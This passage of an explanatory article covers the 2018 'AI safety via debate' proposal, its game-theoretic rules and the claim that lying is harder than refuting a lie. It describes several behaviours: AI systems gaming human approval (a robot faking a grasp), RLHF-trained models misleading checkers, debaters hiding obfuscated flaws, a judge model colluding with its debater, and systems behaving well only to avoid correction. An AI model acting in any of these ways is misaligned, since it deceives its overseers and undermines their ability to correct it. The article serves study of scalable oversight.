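# The 2018 AI safety via debate proposal and its argument that honesty wins

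## Why judging an AI's answer becomes hard, and what was proposed in 2018

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence systems whose work people can no longer check for themselves. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue about their answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018, when all three worked at the AI company OpenAI. Debate is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with ensuring that AI systems "reliably do what humans want" (*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019).

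The three researchers hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win a debate. If so, a judge could get reliable answers from systems far more capable than the judge. Debate is an indirect way to train an AI, and the reason for using it lies in a simpler, earlier method.

### Training by human approval

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and learns to favour what scored well. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, and for many tasks nobody knows how. For example, a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of heights and velocities.

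In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, replaced the written rule with a person's judgments. Their simulated robot began by moving at random. Periodically, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second model, which DeepMind (2017) calls the "reward predictor", learned to score behaviour to match the person's choices, and the robot trained against that score. The person then compared more clips, mostly those where the predictor was least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 judgments, which took less than an hour of the person's time, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. A scoring rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

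This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became the most popular way to finish training language models. It rewards whatever people approve of, and a system can win approval without doing the task. In the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. This simple fix was possible because a person who knew where the hand really was could see the trick at once.

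For harder tasks, there may be no person who can judge the answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of medical malpractice, where deciding whether an injury qualifies can depend on details of both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than anyone can do in their head. People also bring biases to questions they are able to understand. A system that learns only from human ratings can exploit these limits without any intent to deceive, because it may have no standard for truth apart from what people rate highly.

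In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future. Researchers have since looked for the effect in language models, with mixed success. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They then gave people three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. After approval training, the checkers accepted the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, while its correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering setups, among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the checkers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

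In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in the code used by Wen and colleagues. The software cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 88% of cases, and the model that supplied the scores never saw the passage. Under those conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing. When they repaired one of the question-answering experiments, accuracy rose with training and the gap between score and correctness disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the figures from Wen and colleagues are a poor guide to how large the effect is in ordinary training.

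*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used a different measurement, and its results also fit the original worry. It compared a model before and after approval training and found that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

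### A ladder of tasks

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a person needs in order to supervise them.

1. The person can do the task. Picking up a block is an example, and so is labelling a photograph. The person demonstrates and the system imitates.
2. The person cannot do the task but recognises a good result. This is the backflip case, and approval training suits it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving explained that he is bad at gymnastics and can nonetheless tell when someone has done a flip gracefully.
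3. The person cannot tell a good result from a bad one until somebody points out the flaw. Irving's illustration is a 300-page book with one malicious argument buried in the middle. A reader could easily miss it, and would see the problem if a critic named the page. Here one would train a system to find flaws as well as a system to write the book.
4. The person cannot tell whether the flaw is real. The critic may be mistaken about that page, or may be lying about it, so the person needs to hear the author's reply, and perhaps the critic's answer to the reply.

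The sequence can continue past four steps because a criticism of a criticism can have flaws too. Irving and colleagues see its natural limit as a full debate, in which two agents keep attacking and defending until the person has enough information to decide.

Judging an answer can be hard even without superhuman machines. Irving pointed to an experiment in which social scientists answered job advertisements with pairs of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and one under a Black-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names got more calls back. An employer can understand every word of a résumé and still judge it badly, and a critic who says "you may be reacting to the name" might improve the decision. The debate proposal depends on people changing their minds when they hear such criticism, and it is uncertain whether they do.

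### How the idea arose, and the state of AI at the time

Debate grew out of amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those (breaking them down further where necessary), and the person assembles the final answer. Irving saw two problems. First, the person has to think of the right sub-questions. Well-meaning recruiters, for example, might go through a candidate's whole file without asking whether the name had influenced them. Second, he feared that breaking questions down would be slow, and that developers would then prefer faster and less safe training methods.

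He had been considering another scheme, in which one module explains an AI's answers, a second explains the explanations, and so on, but he thought it piled up "ridiculous epicycles". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, changed his view. He told the Future of Life Institute that if the first module looks for flaws in the answer and the next looks for flaws in the first module's criticisms, the scheme becomes a two-player game, and AlphaGo had just shown how well machine learning could handle such games.

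In 2018, AI was strongest in games, and programs had reached impressive levels in Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. Irving and colleagues wrote that unrestricted dialogue models, by contrast, "remain far from human performance". In *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's post of May 3, 2018 announcing the work, Amodei and Irving called the language modelling of the day insufficient for the purpose. They therefore ran their first test on pictures, with debaters who revealed single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. Ten months later, Irving described OpenAI's language experiments as "zero step" or one-step debate, meaning that a single system answered a question and a person judged the answer. The 2018 paper consists largely of analysis because nobody had yet watched two machines debate in words under this scheme.

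Language models have since become good enough to argue at length, and researchers now try debate as a training method. One example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training where an AI model supplies the ratings in place of people. (Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task.)

In 2018, Amodei and Irving wanted to train AI systems for tasks far beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences. "AI safety via debate" adds that a safe method should produce systems about as strong as those produced by unsafe methods. Debate supplies a training signal for goals that are hard to specify, but Amodei and Irving said that it does not make a system robust to inputs unlike those it trained on.

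### The game theory, with a cake

The case for debate uses four terms that can be explained with the example of two people sharing a cake. One person cuts the cake in two, and the other chooses a piece.

We can score each player by how far their share is above or below half. If the cutter makes pieces of 70% and 30% and the chooser takes the larger, the chooser scores +20 and the cutter −20. The two scores always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. This makes it a **zero-sum game**. Debate is also zero-sum, because the judge names one winner.

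**Optimal play** means that each side makes its best available move, given the other side's best reply. Suppose one person cuts a cake, the other chooses a piece, and both want as much as possible. The chooser will take the larger piece and leave the cutter the smaller one, so the cutter does best by cutting the cake in half.

"Cut down the middle" and "take the larger piece" together form a **Nash equilibrium**, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A cutter who cut unevenly would get the smaller piece, and the chooser can't do better when the halves are equal. Irving and colleagues prefer "Nash equilibrium" to "optimal play" partly because they also consider debates in which both sides speak at once, so neither can see the other's move before making its own.

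**Self play** is a way of finding such strategies by training a system against copies of itself. For example, a program that plays both cutter and chooser might start out doing both at random. As chooser, it soon learns that larger pieces score better. Lopsided cuts then lose points, so as cutter it learns to cut closer to the middle. Each role gets a harder opponent as the other improves, so the program needs no teacher. Self play can also go wrong. Once every cut is even, the program gets no more practice in picking the larger piece, and if it forgets how, uneven cuts start to score well again. Irving and colleagues describe this cycle for debate: both agents become honest, they lose the skill of exposing lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory guaranteeing that self play settles down, though it had worked in Go.

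Irving wanted a game between two players with opposed interests because there are efficient ways to compute an equilibrium for such games. With more players, or with interests that partly overlap, computing one is believed to be much harder in general, and the learning algorithms available to him were more complicated and worked less well.

### What the proposal depends on

The cake ends up evenly divided even if both players are greedy. Irving and colleagues wanted a similar game in which agents trained only to win would find that honesty is the best way to win. This depends on their central claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

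The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the judge has no answer key and the agents are trained only on the judge's verdicts. If an honest agent can usually expose a false statement, lying loses debates and training removes it. If false statements are easier to make than to expose, the same training will produce skilled liars, and the verdicts will look just as confident. The agents would then have learned to fool the judge, like the robot that put its hand in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping an object. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in any given setting is an empirical question, and in the 2019 interview Irving said that getting from the claim to a well-aligned system involves "large assumptions". Judging a debate is also harder than choosing the larger piece of a cake, because the judge has to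 work out from the two sides' arguments which one has been refuted.

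## The rules of the debate game

Irving and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which a person wants an answer to a question. A debate then takes five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

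A question may come with material attached. For example, "Should we interview Eve?" could come with Eve's résumé and links to her past work. Answers and statements are usually about a sentence long. The judge picks the winner by following a plain-language instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The word "useful" matters in that instruction because a true statement may not help answer the question. "Eve's résumé is two pages long" may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to interview her. Judging what is useful can also involve values. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if the question is what a person or a company should do next, a good debate has to cover why some actions are better than others, which involves ethics.

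A win-or-lose verdict can encourage a debater who is behind to gamble, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight for the same reason. The debater might gamble on a subtle argument, which could be helpful, or on a lie. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded verdict, in which the judge gives one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. This penalises gambles that make a debater's average result worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind produced graded scores by asking an AI judge for its verdict eight times. If six verdicts favour one debater, it gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. These scores add up to one instead of zero, but the best way to play stays the same.

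Speaking first may also help or hurt a debater. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously or debate each question twice with the order swapped. They also suggest that the judge could give one side a few extra points, just as the player who moves second in Go receives extra points.

### Where to go on vacation

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is the person who wants the vacation.

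Alice says Alaska. The traveller can't tell from this whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the traveller now leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The traveller had forgotten about the passport and leans back towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't find anything wrong with that, Bob wins, and the answer is Bali.

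The traveller could have felt sure of a wrong answer at several points in this exchange. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

If Alice instead responded to Bali by saying "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would lose, even though Hawaii is warm, requires no passport for an American, and might be the best answer anyone has given. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she would be abandoning Alaska instead of defending it.

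Each debater must state its answer at the start and stick to it, a rule called precommitment. This would be a strange rule for a conversation between friends, who are supposed to learn from each other and change their minds. Irving and colleagues accept that because they care about how the debaters behave at the end of training, when both should already be using their best arguments. If Alice could switch whenever her answer ran into trouble, she would have little reason to open with her best one. Since switching loses the debate, a debater that knows Hawaii is the best answer learns to say so at the start.

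If the traveller could reliably compare any two destinations, the debate could stop after the two opening answers. If Alice named anything but the best destination, Bob could name a better one and win, so Alice would have to open with the best. The traveller needs the exchange about passports because they might miss something important when comparing destinations without help.

### Why a short debate can settle a large question

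Alice and Bob never mention that Bali has nicer beaches, or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. We can picture everything they could have said as a tree, where each possible statement is a branch and the possible replies to it are smaller branches. The full reason Bali is the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read, and one debate follows a single path through it.

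*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes another way the vacation debate could go. The debater arguing for Alaska says that Bali is too hot, and its opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first debater then says that Alaska is warm in summer, and the opponent points out that it's January. Alaska loses this debate too, and arguably by more.

Suppose the traveller saw only the debate about passports. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments will win, she would have talked about the heat had that been a winning argument. She chose the passport and lost, which is evidence that she would have lost on the other paths too. The judge can therefore learn something about the debates that never took place from one debate between strong opponents.

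Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. The best opening move depends on all the ways the game could continue, and nobody can examine them all. Still, a game between two strong players is evidence about which of their moves were good, because strong players skip the many obviously bad moves. A beginner can't evaluate the moves but can check the score at the end.

Some arguments seem too long to debate because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues propose that the debater state what the argument has established by its halfway point. The two sides then debate only one half, split that half in two, and continue. An argument of 1,000 steps is reduced to a single step after about ten splits.

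All of this requires strong debaters. Irving gives the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The opponent can win by pointing to that swan, but loses if it can't find it. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the case for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong".

Seven years later, Irving and others at the UK AI Security Institute returned to the comparison with Go in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an imaginary computation that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every path. This would take too much computation to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answer with much less. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think a developer who relies on debate to show that a system is safe would need a proof that the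 short game comes close enough to the full computation.

### How it differs from a trial or a debating contest

In their announcement, Irving and colleagues compare the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allow arguments of any kind, whereas courts restrict what each side may present. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* suggests that debate designers could learn from those restrictions. Courts admit evidence by default but make many exceptions, often because the people who decide the facts are fallible.

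In the 2018 game, Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to argue for something false, as a team might in a debate contest where sides are assigned. Irving and colleagues did not want to reward an agent for fooling people, since that would train deception directly. They also point out that nobody knows in advance exactly what counts as fooling a person. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes letting judges declare a tie. If telling the truth is the winning strategy, ties should be common between strong debaters, because anyone who disagreed with a true answer would lose.

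The proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, but experimenters often assign sides instead. In their own image experiments, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar, partly because human debaters may prefer to tell the truth. They argue that if the honest side can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which compares ways for weaker language models to supervise stronger ones, uses both "assigned-role" debates, in which neither debater chooses its side, and "open-role" debates, in which one debater chooses which answer to argue for.

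The Google DeepMind researchers assigned no sides, but their scoring has a similar effect to assigning them. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a copy of that model criticises it. The critic scores only to the extent that the judge rejects the solution. One version of the critic's instructions asks it to confirm correct solutions, but it gains nothing by doing so. When the solution is correct, the critic can raise its score only by misleading the judge, a situation the 2018 rules were meant to avoid.

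In competitive debating, a team loses credit if it leaves any argument unanswered, but in Irving and colleagues' game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. This rule is needed to keep debates short. If every point required a reply, a debater could make twenty points and the debate would have to follow all twenty branches. The rule also makes lying risky, because a liar can lose over any one of its statements.

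People may find the rule hard to apply. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Alice should win, but the judge may still be thinking about the convincing point. Irving and colleagues expect judges will need explicit instructions for cases like this. They would also tell judges to punish a debater whose opponent shows it was misleading, even if the original question remains unanswered.

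The rule works less well when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. A doctor might suspect an illness from four mild symptoms, none of which is proof alone. If the other side could win by saying that one symptom has other possible causes, the doctor's reasonable conclusion would always lose. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They want experiments before anyone relies on this, because people often struggle to judge arguments about probability.

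### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate. If a debater could never win by saying so, debates on these questions would produce wrong answers that look just like right ones. Irving and colleagues would therefore instruct the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If debaters didn't have to justify it, "nobody can know" would be a safe reply to any question.

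In the vacation debate, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the traveller doesn't think is offset by a hard-to-compare advantage of Alaska.

Irving and colleagues also describe how a debater can show that ignorance is justified. In their example, the question is who would win a certain game with best play, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the game can't be settled in that many moves. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. If Alice survives, she has shown that the result depends on lines of play longer than the debate allows.

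The judge must not reward pleading ignorance too generously, since debate would be useless if that were always the best strategy. Developers would notice this failure, but they might not notice the opposite one, in which Alice confidently answers a question she should have declined and Bob is too weak to show her mistake.

### Long documents and short statements

The judge can't read the whole internet to decide which article about cats is best, or examine every part of a 10-gigapixel image of the sky. The debaters can therefore show the judge small pieces of this material, such as part of a webpage or a small region of the image. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters must be unable to fake these pieces. If the debaters disagree about whether a coin landed heads or tails and the judge never sees the coin, the debate is useless.

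The same rules apply to long answers. If someone wants a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing (central banks buying bonds to stimulate the economy), each debater writes a full summary at the start, and then they argue about whose is better by pointing to short passages. One debate can cover an entire book this way, whereas debating each word as it was written would be impractical. This also lets Alice warn the judge about a dangerous passage in Bob's answer while most of that answer stays hidden.

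The debaters' statements are short partly for safety. Irving and colleagues worry that a very capable system might manipulate a person through text alone, but they think it is unlikely to do so with one short sentence. If manipulation takes several statements, the other debater has a chance to point it out and win.

When the Google DeepMind researchers set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they sometimes left the critic without room to explain a point that might have helped the judge.

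### Replacing most of the human judging

Training may require far more debates than people have time to read. Irving and colleagues would have people judge some of the debates and train a model to predict their verdicts. The model, a version of the reward predictor from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), would judge most of the debates. Developers could check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

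Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than debating, so the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Irving was less sure of this in 2019. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a judge must reach human level before it can train a debater, there is a "problematic bootstrapping issue", because developers would first have to align the judge. He hoped that checking whether one statement is consistent with the next would be easier than long reasoning, but considered the matter unresolved.

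Buhl and colleagues distinguish between mistakes people make and mistakes the model makes in imitating people. They expect random errors of both kinds to average out during training, but they are concerned about systematic errors, such as a bias that makes people believe a certain kind of false claim. They also consider that a capable judge model might misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system it is meant to judge.

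### Using the system after training

After training, people can use a debater without running a debate, by asking it a question and stopping after step 2, when it gives its answer. The debater learned to open with answers it could defend, so if training worked, its opening answer should be good. For a system that takes actions, such as one controlling a robot, Irving and colleagues would hold one debate per action during training and none afterwards.

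Irving described two ways to use the system more carefully to the Future of Life Institute. The system could simulate 1,000 debates on the question and use the learned judge to see which answer holds up, much as a Go program plays out many games before choosing a move. Or the person could judge a few debates and also learn the reasons for the answer. He expected people to use the system in these ways for important questions, and said that "at test time, we are also going to debate".

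Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates for as long as the system is in use, because it may meet situations unlike those it trained on, or may have behaved well in training only to avoid correction. In their plan for an AI agent that does research inside a sealed data centre, debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. The agent's final research paper goes through several more debates, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them.

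## The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

People can rely on a debater's opening answer only if training has taught it to open with the truth. Irving and colleagues rest that hope on what they call the central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call it an empirical question and don't define "harder". The word could mean several things:

1. For every lie, there is a reply that would expose it.
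2. An opponent with the same ability as the liar can find that reply.
3. The reply takes less effort to find than the lie took to invent.
4. The judge accepts the reply and rules against the liar.

Irving and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. They warn that a much stronger Alice might get away with lies that Bob can't refute, which concerns Bob's ability. When they compare debate with amplification, they write that debate assumes lying is harder than arguing against a lie "given a human judge", which also involves the judge's reaction.

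### How one meaning can hold while another fails

Suppose Alice secretly multiplies two 300-digit primes, shows everyone the product, and says that neither prime begins with a 7, though one does. Naming that prime would expose her, because the judge could check it with one division on a computer. But Bob can't find it, since nobody knows a practical way to factor a number that large. He may be just as clever as Alice, who knows the primes only because she chose them.

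Obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, raise a similar problem. Buhl and colleagues say that debate still needs, among other things, a solution to this problem.

Refuting a lie can also be possible but take a lot of work. In Irving's black swan example, denying that any exist takes a second, while finding the only one might take years. Bob still wins if he has the years and the judge believes his evidence. Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes much more effort than producing it, describes this kind of imbalance.

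The judge may also reject a reply that is correct and easy to make. For example, a game show hides a prize behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it's empty. Alice says that switching to the remaining door makes no difference. Bob correctly replies that the first pick is right only one time in three, so switching wins the other two times. Many people don't believe this argument when they first hear it, and if the judge doesn't either, Alice wins the debate.

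This gets harder when the judge doesn't know the subject at all. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how their team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways for people to get correct and helpful answers from experts in fields they don't know themselves.

The effort a refutation takes matters in training, where a system learns only from the replies it has tried, but not between perfect players, who find every good reply that exists. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, two researchers disagreed about what debate needs to assume. One thought it requires us to assume that convincing dishonest replies can't always be found. The other preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. The weaker assumption is easier to believe but offers less protection, since a debater that trains for longer or searches better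 might find those replies.

The list above covers what happens to lies, but debate also requires that honest debaters be safe from false refutations of true statements. If Bob can always produce a convincing objection, whether or not Alice told the truth, the judge learns nothing from hearing one.

### Similar claims that are different

Some summaries of debate state its assumption as "true arguments are more persuasive". This describes how convincing each side sounds, but a lie can sound better than the truth and still lose once somebody answers it. A salesman's pitch might attract more customers than an accurate description, until a rival mentions that the price doesn't include installation.

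In their announcement, Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than pixels that make a convincing case for a lie. But an average advantage for the truth isn't enough when debaters are trained to win. If 99 lies in 100 are unconvincing and the opponent can't refute the other one, training will push a debater toward that one. Experiments that count how often honest debaters win can miss this problem if the debaters haven't trained long enough to find such a lie.

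A similar claim comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. In slides on debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give it as part of their motivation: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." A sudoku puzzle might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. This helps explain how a person could judge an answer they couldn't have produced.

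However, the honest debater doesn't necessarily have the easier job, because the judge only has to check a flaw that the honest debater has to find. Alice can claim without doing any work that an enormous sudoku has no solution, but if it does have one, Bob has to solve the puzzle to refute her.

People also say that liars end up contradicting themselves. Contradictions are useful to a judge, who can notice them without knowing the subject, but a careful liar can avoid them. Someone who falsely claims to have spent the evening at home alone can keep repeating that story, while an honest person may contradict themselves by misremembering what time they had dinner.

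### Why a lie might lose

One reason lying may be harder than refuting a lie is that a lie often requires more lies to support it. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the rectangle green at the top or bottom. Bob now needs another explanation that fits everything both of them have said about the picture.

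A false total on a restaurant bill has the same weakness. If the total is wrong, either a subtotal is wrong or somebody added the subtotals incorrectly, so an opponent can trace the error to a single line.

When Irving and colleagues played the photograph game informally at OpenAI, they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie". This is some evidence that lying takes more effort than refuting, at least for people who have to invent details on the spot. A machine that could work out its whole story before the debate might not need the extra time.

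The rule that a debater can win by exposing one flaw makes supporting lies riskier for a liar. Suppose a false answer needs ten supporting lies, and Bob has an independent 10% chance of exposing each one. The liar gets away with all ten only about 35% of the time. But an honest debater who makes ten statements, each with a 10% chance of containing a careless mistake, would run the same risk, so the rule helps honesty only if honest debaters give their opponents fewer flaws to expose than liars do.

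Irving and colleagues also rely on the debaters being about equally strong. Self play makes this easy to arrange, because the same network can play both sides. In 2018, Christiano didn't consider the shared network a large advantage, and he pointed out that a model will in practice be better at arguing some sides than others.

The debaters' equal strength isn't a reason to expect the truth to win. When two equally good chess players start from a position in which White is already winning, the position decides the game. The proposal's central claim is that the honest debater has the better position.

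Irving and colleagues suggest that each debater could also see the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes, so this is roughly like letting Bob read Alice's thoughts. They expect this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob could know for certain that Alice is lying and still be unable to convince the judge.

### Ngo's case for debate, and the replies

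AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), defends the method in nine points, including a comparison with Go and the idea of punishing debaters for even minor errors. Such punishments would make it riskier to tell a lie that needs many supporting details, but they would also penalize honest mistakes more heavily.

Ngo also cites Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. In Ngo's version, speakers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to identify the more correct arguments. If this is right, people have long been doing what the judge does in a debate.

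Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this. He argued that the ability to be persuaded by a new kind of argument has to spread before anyone can gain by making such arguments, so it must have been useful for something besides winning. He added that if arguments served only to persuade, there would be no reason for persuasive ones to help us build a spaceship. Ngo accepted this and said he had meant to include the listeners' side of the contest.

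In his other reply, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that writes sentences and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. Our ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed in response to persuasion by other humans, so he expects it to fail against something that searches much harder for sentences we will rate highly.

He explained this by treating a sentence's rating as its real value plus an error, with the two varying independently in bell curves around zero. If both have a variance of 1, a sentence with a rating of 3 will on average have a value of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. If the variance of the error is 10, a sentence with a rating of 11 will on average have a value of 1 and an error of 10. That sentence is still better than average, but most of its rating is error. The problem gets worse if people make much larger errors about some kinds of sentences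 than others, because a search for high ratings will tend to find those kinds.

Yudkowsky compared this with AltaVista, an early web search engine. Counting how often a page used the word "omelet" was a good way to find omelet recipes until advertisers started filling their pages with the word.

Ngo agreed with this argument and considered it a reason to want debate. He hopes debate will raise the complexity of the arguments that people can reliably evaluate. He expects it to fail eventually, but hopes it first helps researchers find an alignment method that scales further. He said he didn't have strong intuitions about whether the hope is justified.

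This position is more modest than the central claim, since it only requires lying to be harder than refuting lies up to some level of ability. Developers would then need to know when their debaters had passed that level. They couldn't tell from the judge's confidence, because a judge who has been fooled feels as sure as one who hasn't.

Another commenter, William_S, thought the danger would be smaller if people judged one step at a time. If the machine could only write single steps of a mathematical proof, and the judge assessed each step without seeing the earlier ones, there would be little room for manipulation. A long proof can consist entirely of simple steps, but nobody knows whether arguments about other subjects can be split up the same way.

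Charlie Steiner criticised the comparison with Go. In Go, we know the rules and how to score the result, and we only need help searching through possible games. Steiner pointed out that people don't know the rules of good moral argument this well, and that a powerful search will look for any weaknesses in how they judge. An argument might change a judge in something like a way that stops the opponent from winning, which no move in Go can do to the board.

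Rafael Harth replied that this was only a problem for moral questions. He suggested that developers could train debaters on physics and mathematics and later ask them for a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner answered that deciding what counts as "aligned" is a moral question too. Even with an agreed definition, he thought the answer would depend on how bad people are at judging arguments. Ngo preferred to ask debaters about candidate training methods and approaches to AI research, because he expected that many techniques would produce safe systems.

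### When there is no lie to expose, or no way to expose it

Irving and colleagues give the simplest case in which the central claim fails, a coin toss that the judge never sees. Alice and Bob both see the coin land heads. Alice says "heads" and Bob says "tails". Whatever Alice says to support heads, Bob can say to support tails. His lie doesn't need any supporting lies, because the result isn't connected to anything the judge knows. The judge can only guess, and will be right half the time.

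Debaters can also mislead without saying anything false. In Irving and colleagues' image experiments, a debater can't lie about the pixels it reveals, but it can choose pixels that make one digit look like another. The central claim doesn't directly cover this because there is no lie to refute. The judge has to understand that the selection was misleading and penalise it.

Simulations that involve chance are a harder case. Suppose someone asks what usually happens to a gambler who bets one dollar on heads 100 times. Alice shows a simulated run in which every toss comes up heads and the gambler wins $100. Each toss is plausible, since heads is as likely as tails, but the probability of the whole run is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30.

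Bob can't win just by pointing out that number, because every specific sequence of 100 tosses is equally unlikely. He needs a measurement that shows something is wrong, such as the number of heads, which should be around 50. In a weather simulation, Alice could choose many small random fluctuations that together steer a storm towards a city, and Bob might have nothing so simple to count. Irving and colleagues doubt that a revealing measurement exists in general.

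Irving and colleagues consider two other remedies. The first is for Bob to show a different run that is just as plausible and gives a different answer, which would suggest that single runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice had shown a typical run. The second remedy is to include all the random choices in the question, so that only one run is correct. They think that practical systems probably couldn't learn to debate such a question, especially if small changes have large effects. They leave the problem open.

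Even a clear lie can be hard to refute when it concerns private information. Soon after the proposal came out, readers discussed whether a company could have two suppliers debate which of them it should buy from. If one supplier lies about what goes into its product, the other probably can't refute it, because it doesn't know its rival's production methods. Each supplier therefore has a reason to lie about whatever only it knows.

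Even if two AI debaters start with the same documents, one can gain private information by computing something the other hasn't. Suppose Alice spends a week before the debate simulating how a bridge behaves in high winds. The simulated bridge collapses, but she tells the judge that it stood. Bob is equally capable, but he spent his week on a different calculation and can't repeat hers during the debate.

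Repeatedly splitting the simulation in half, as Irving and colleagues propose for long arguments, doesn't help Bob, because he has to say which half contains the false step and he doesn't know. If one of 1,000 steps is false, guessing at each split will lead him to it about one time in 1,000.

Sharing activations could help here. Christiano suggested that it might let one debater learn of subtle flaws the other had introduced. If Alice ran the simulation inside her own network, Bob could see the real result. If she ran it on a separate computer, the developers could give him the records. Bob would then know where the false step was and could use the splitting procedure to lead the judge to it.

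## The argument that honesty wins under optimal play

Irving and colleagues start from a claim about a game, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and hope to reach a conclusion about machines, that debaters trained by self play will be honest. They don't offer this as a proof. They write that if the central claim is true, "we can hope for" the rest. Step by step, the argument is:

1. In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
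2. A debater who lies therefore does worse than one who tells the truth, as long as the opponent makes the best reply.
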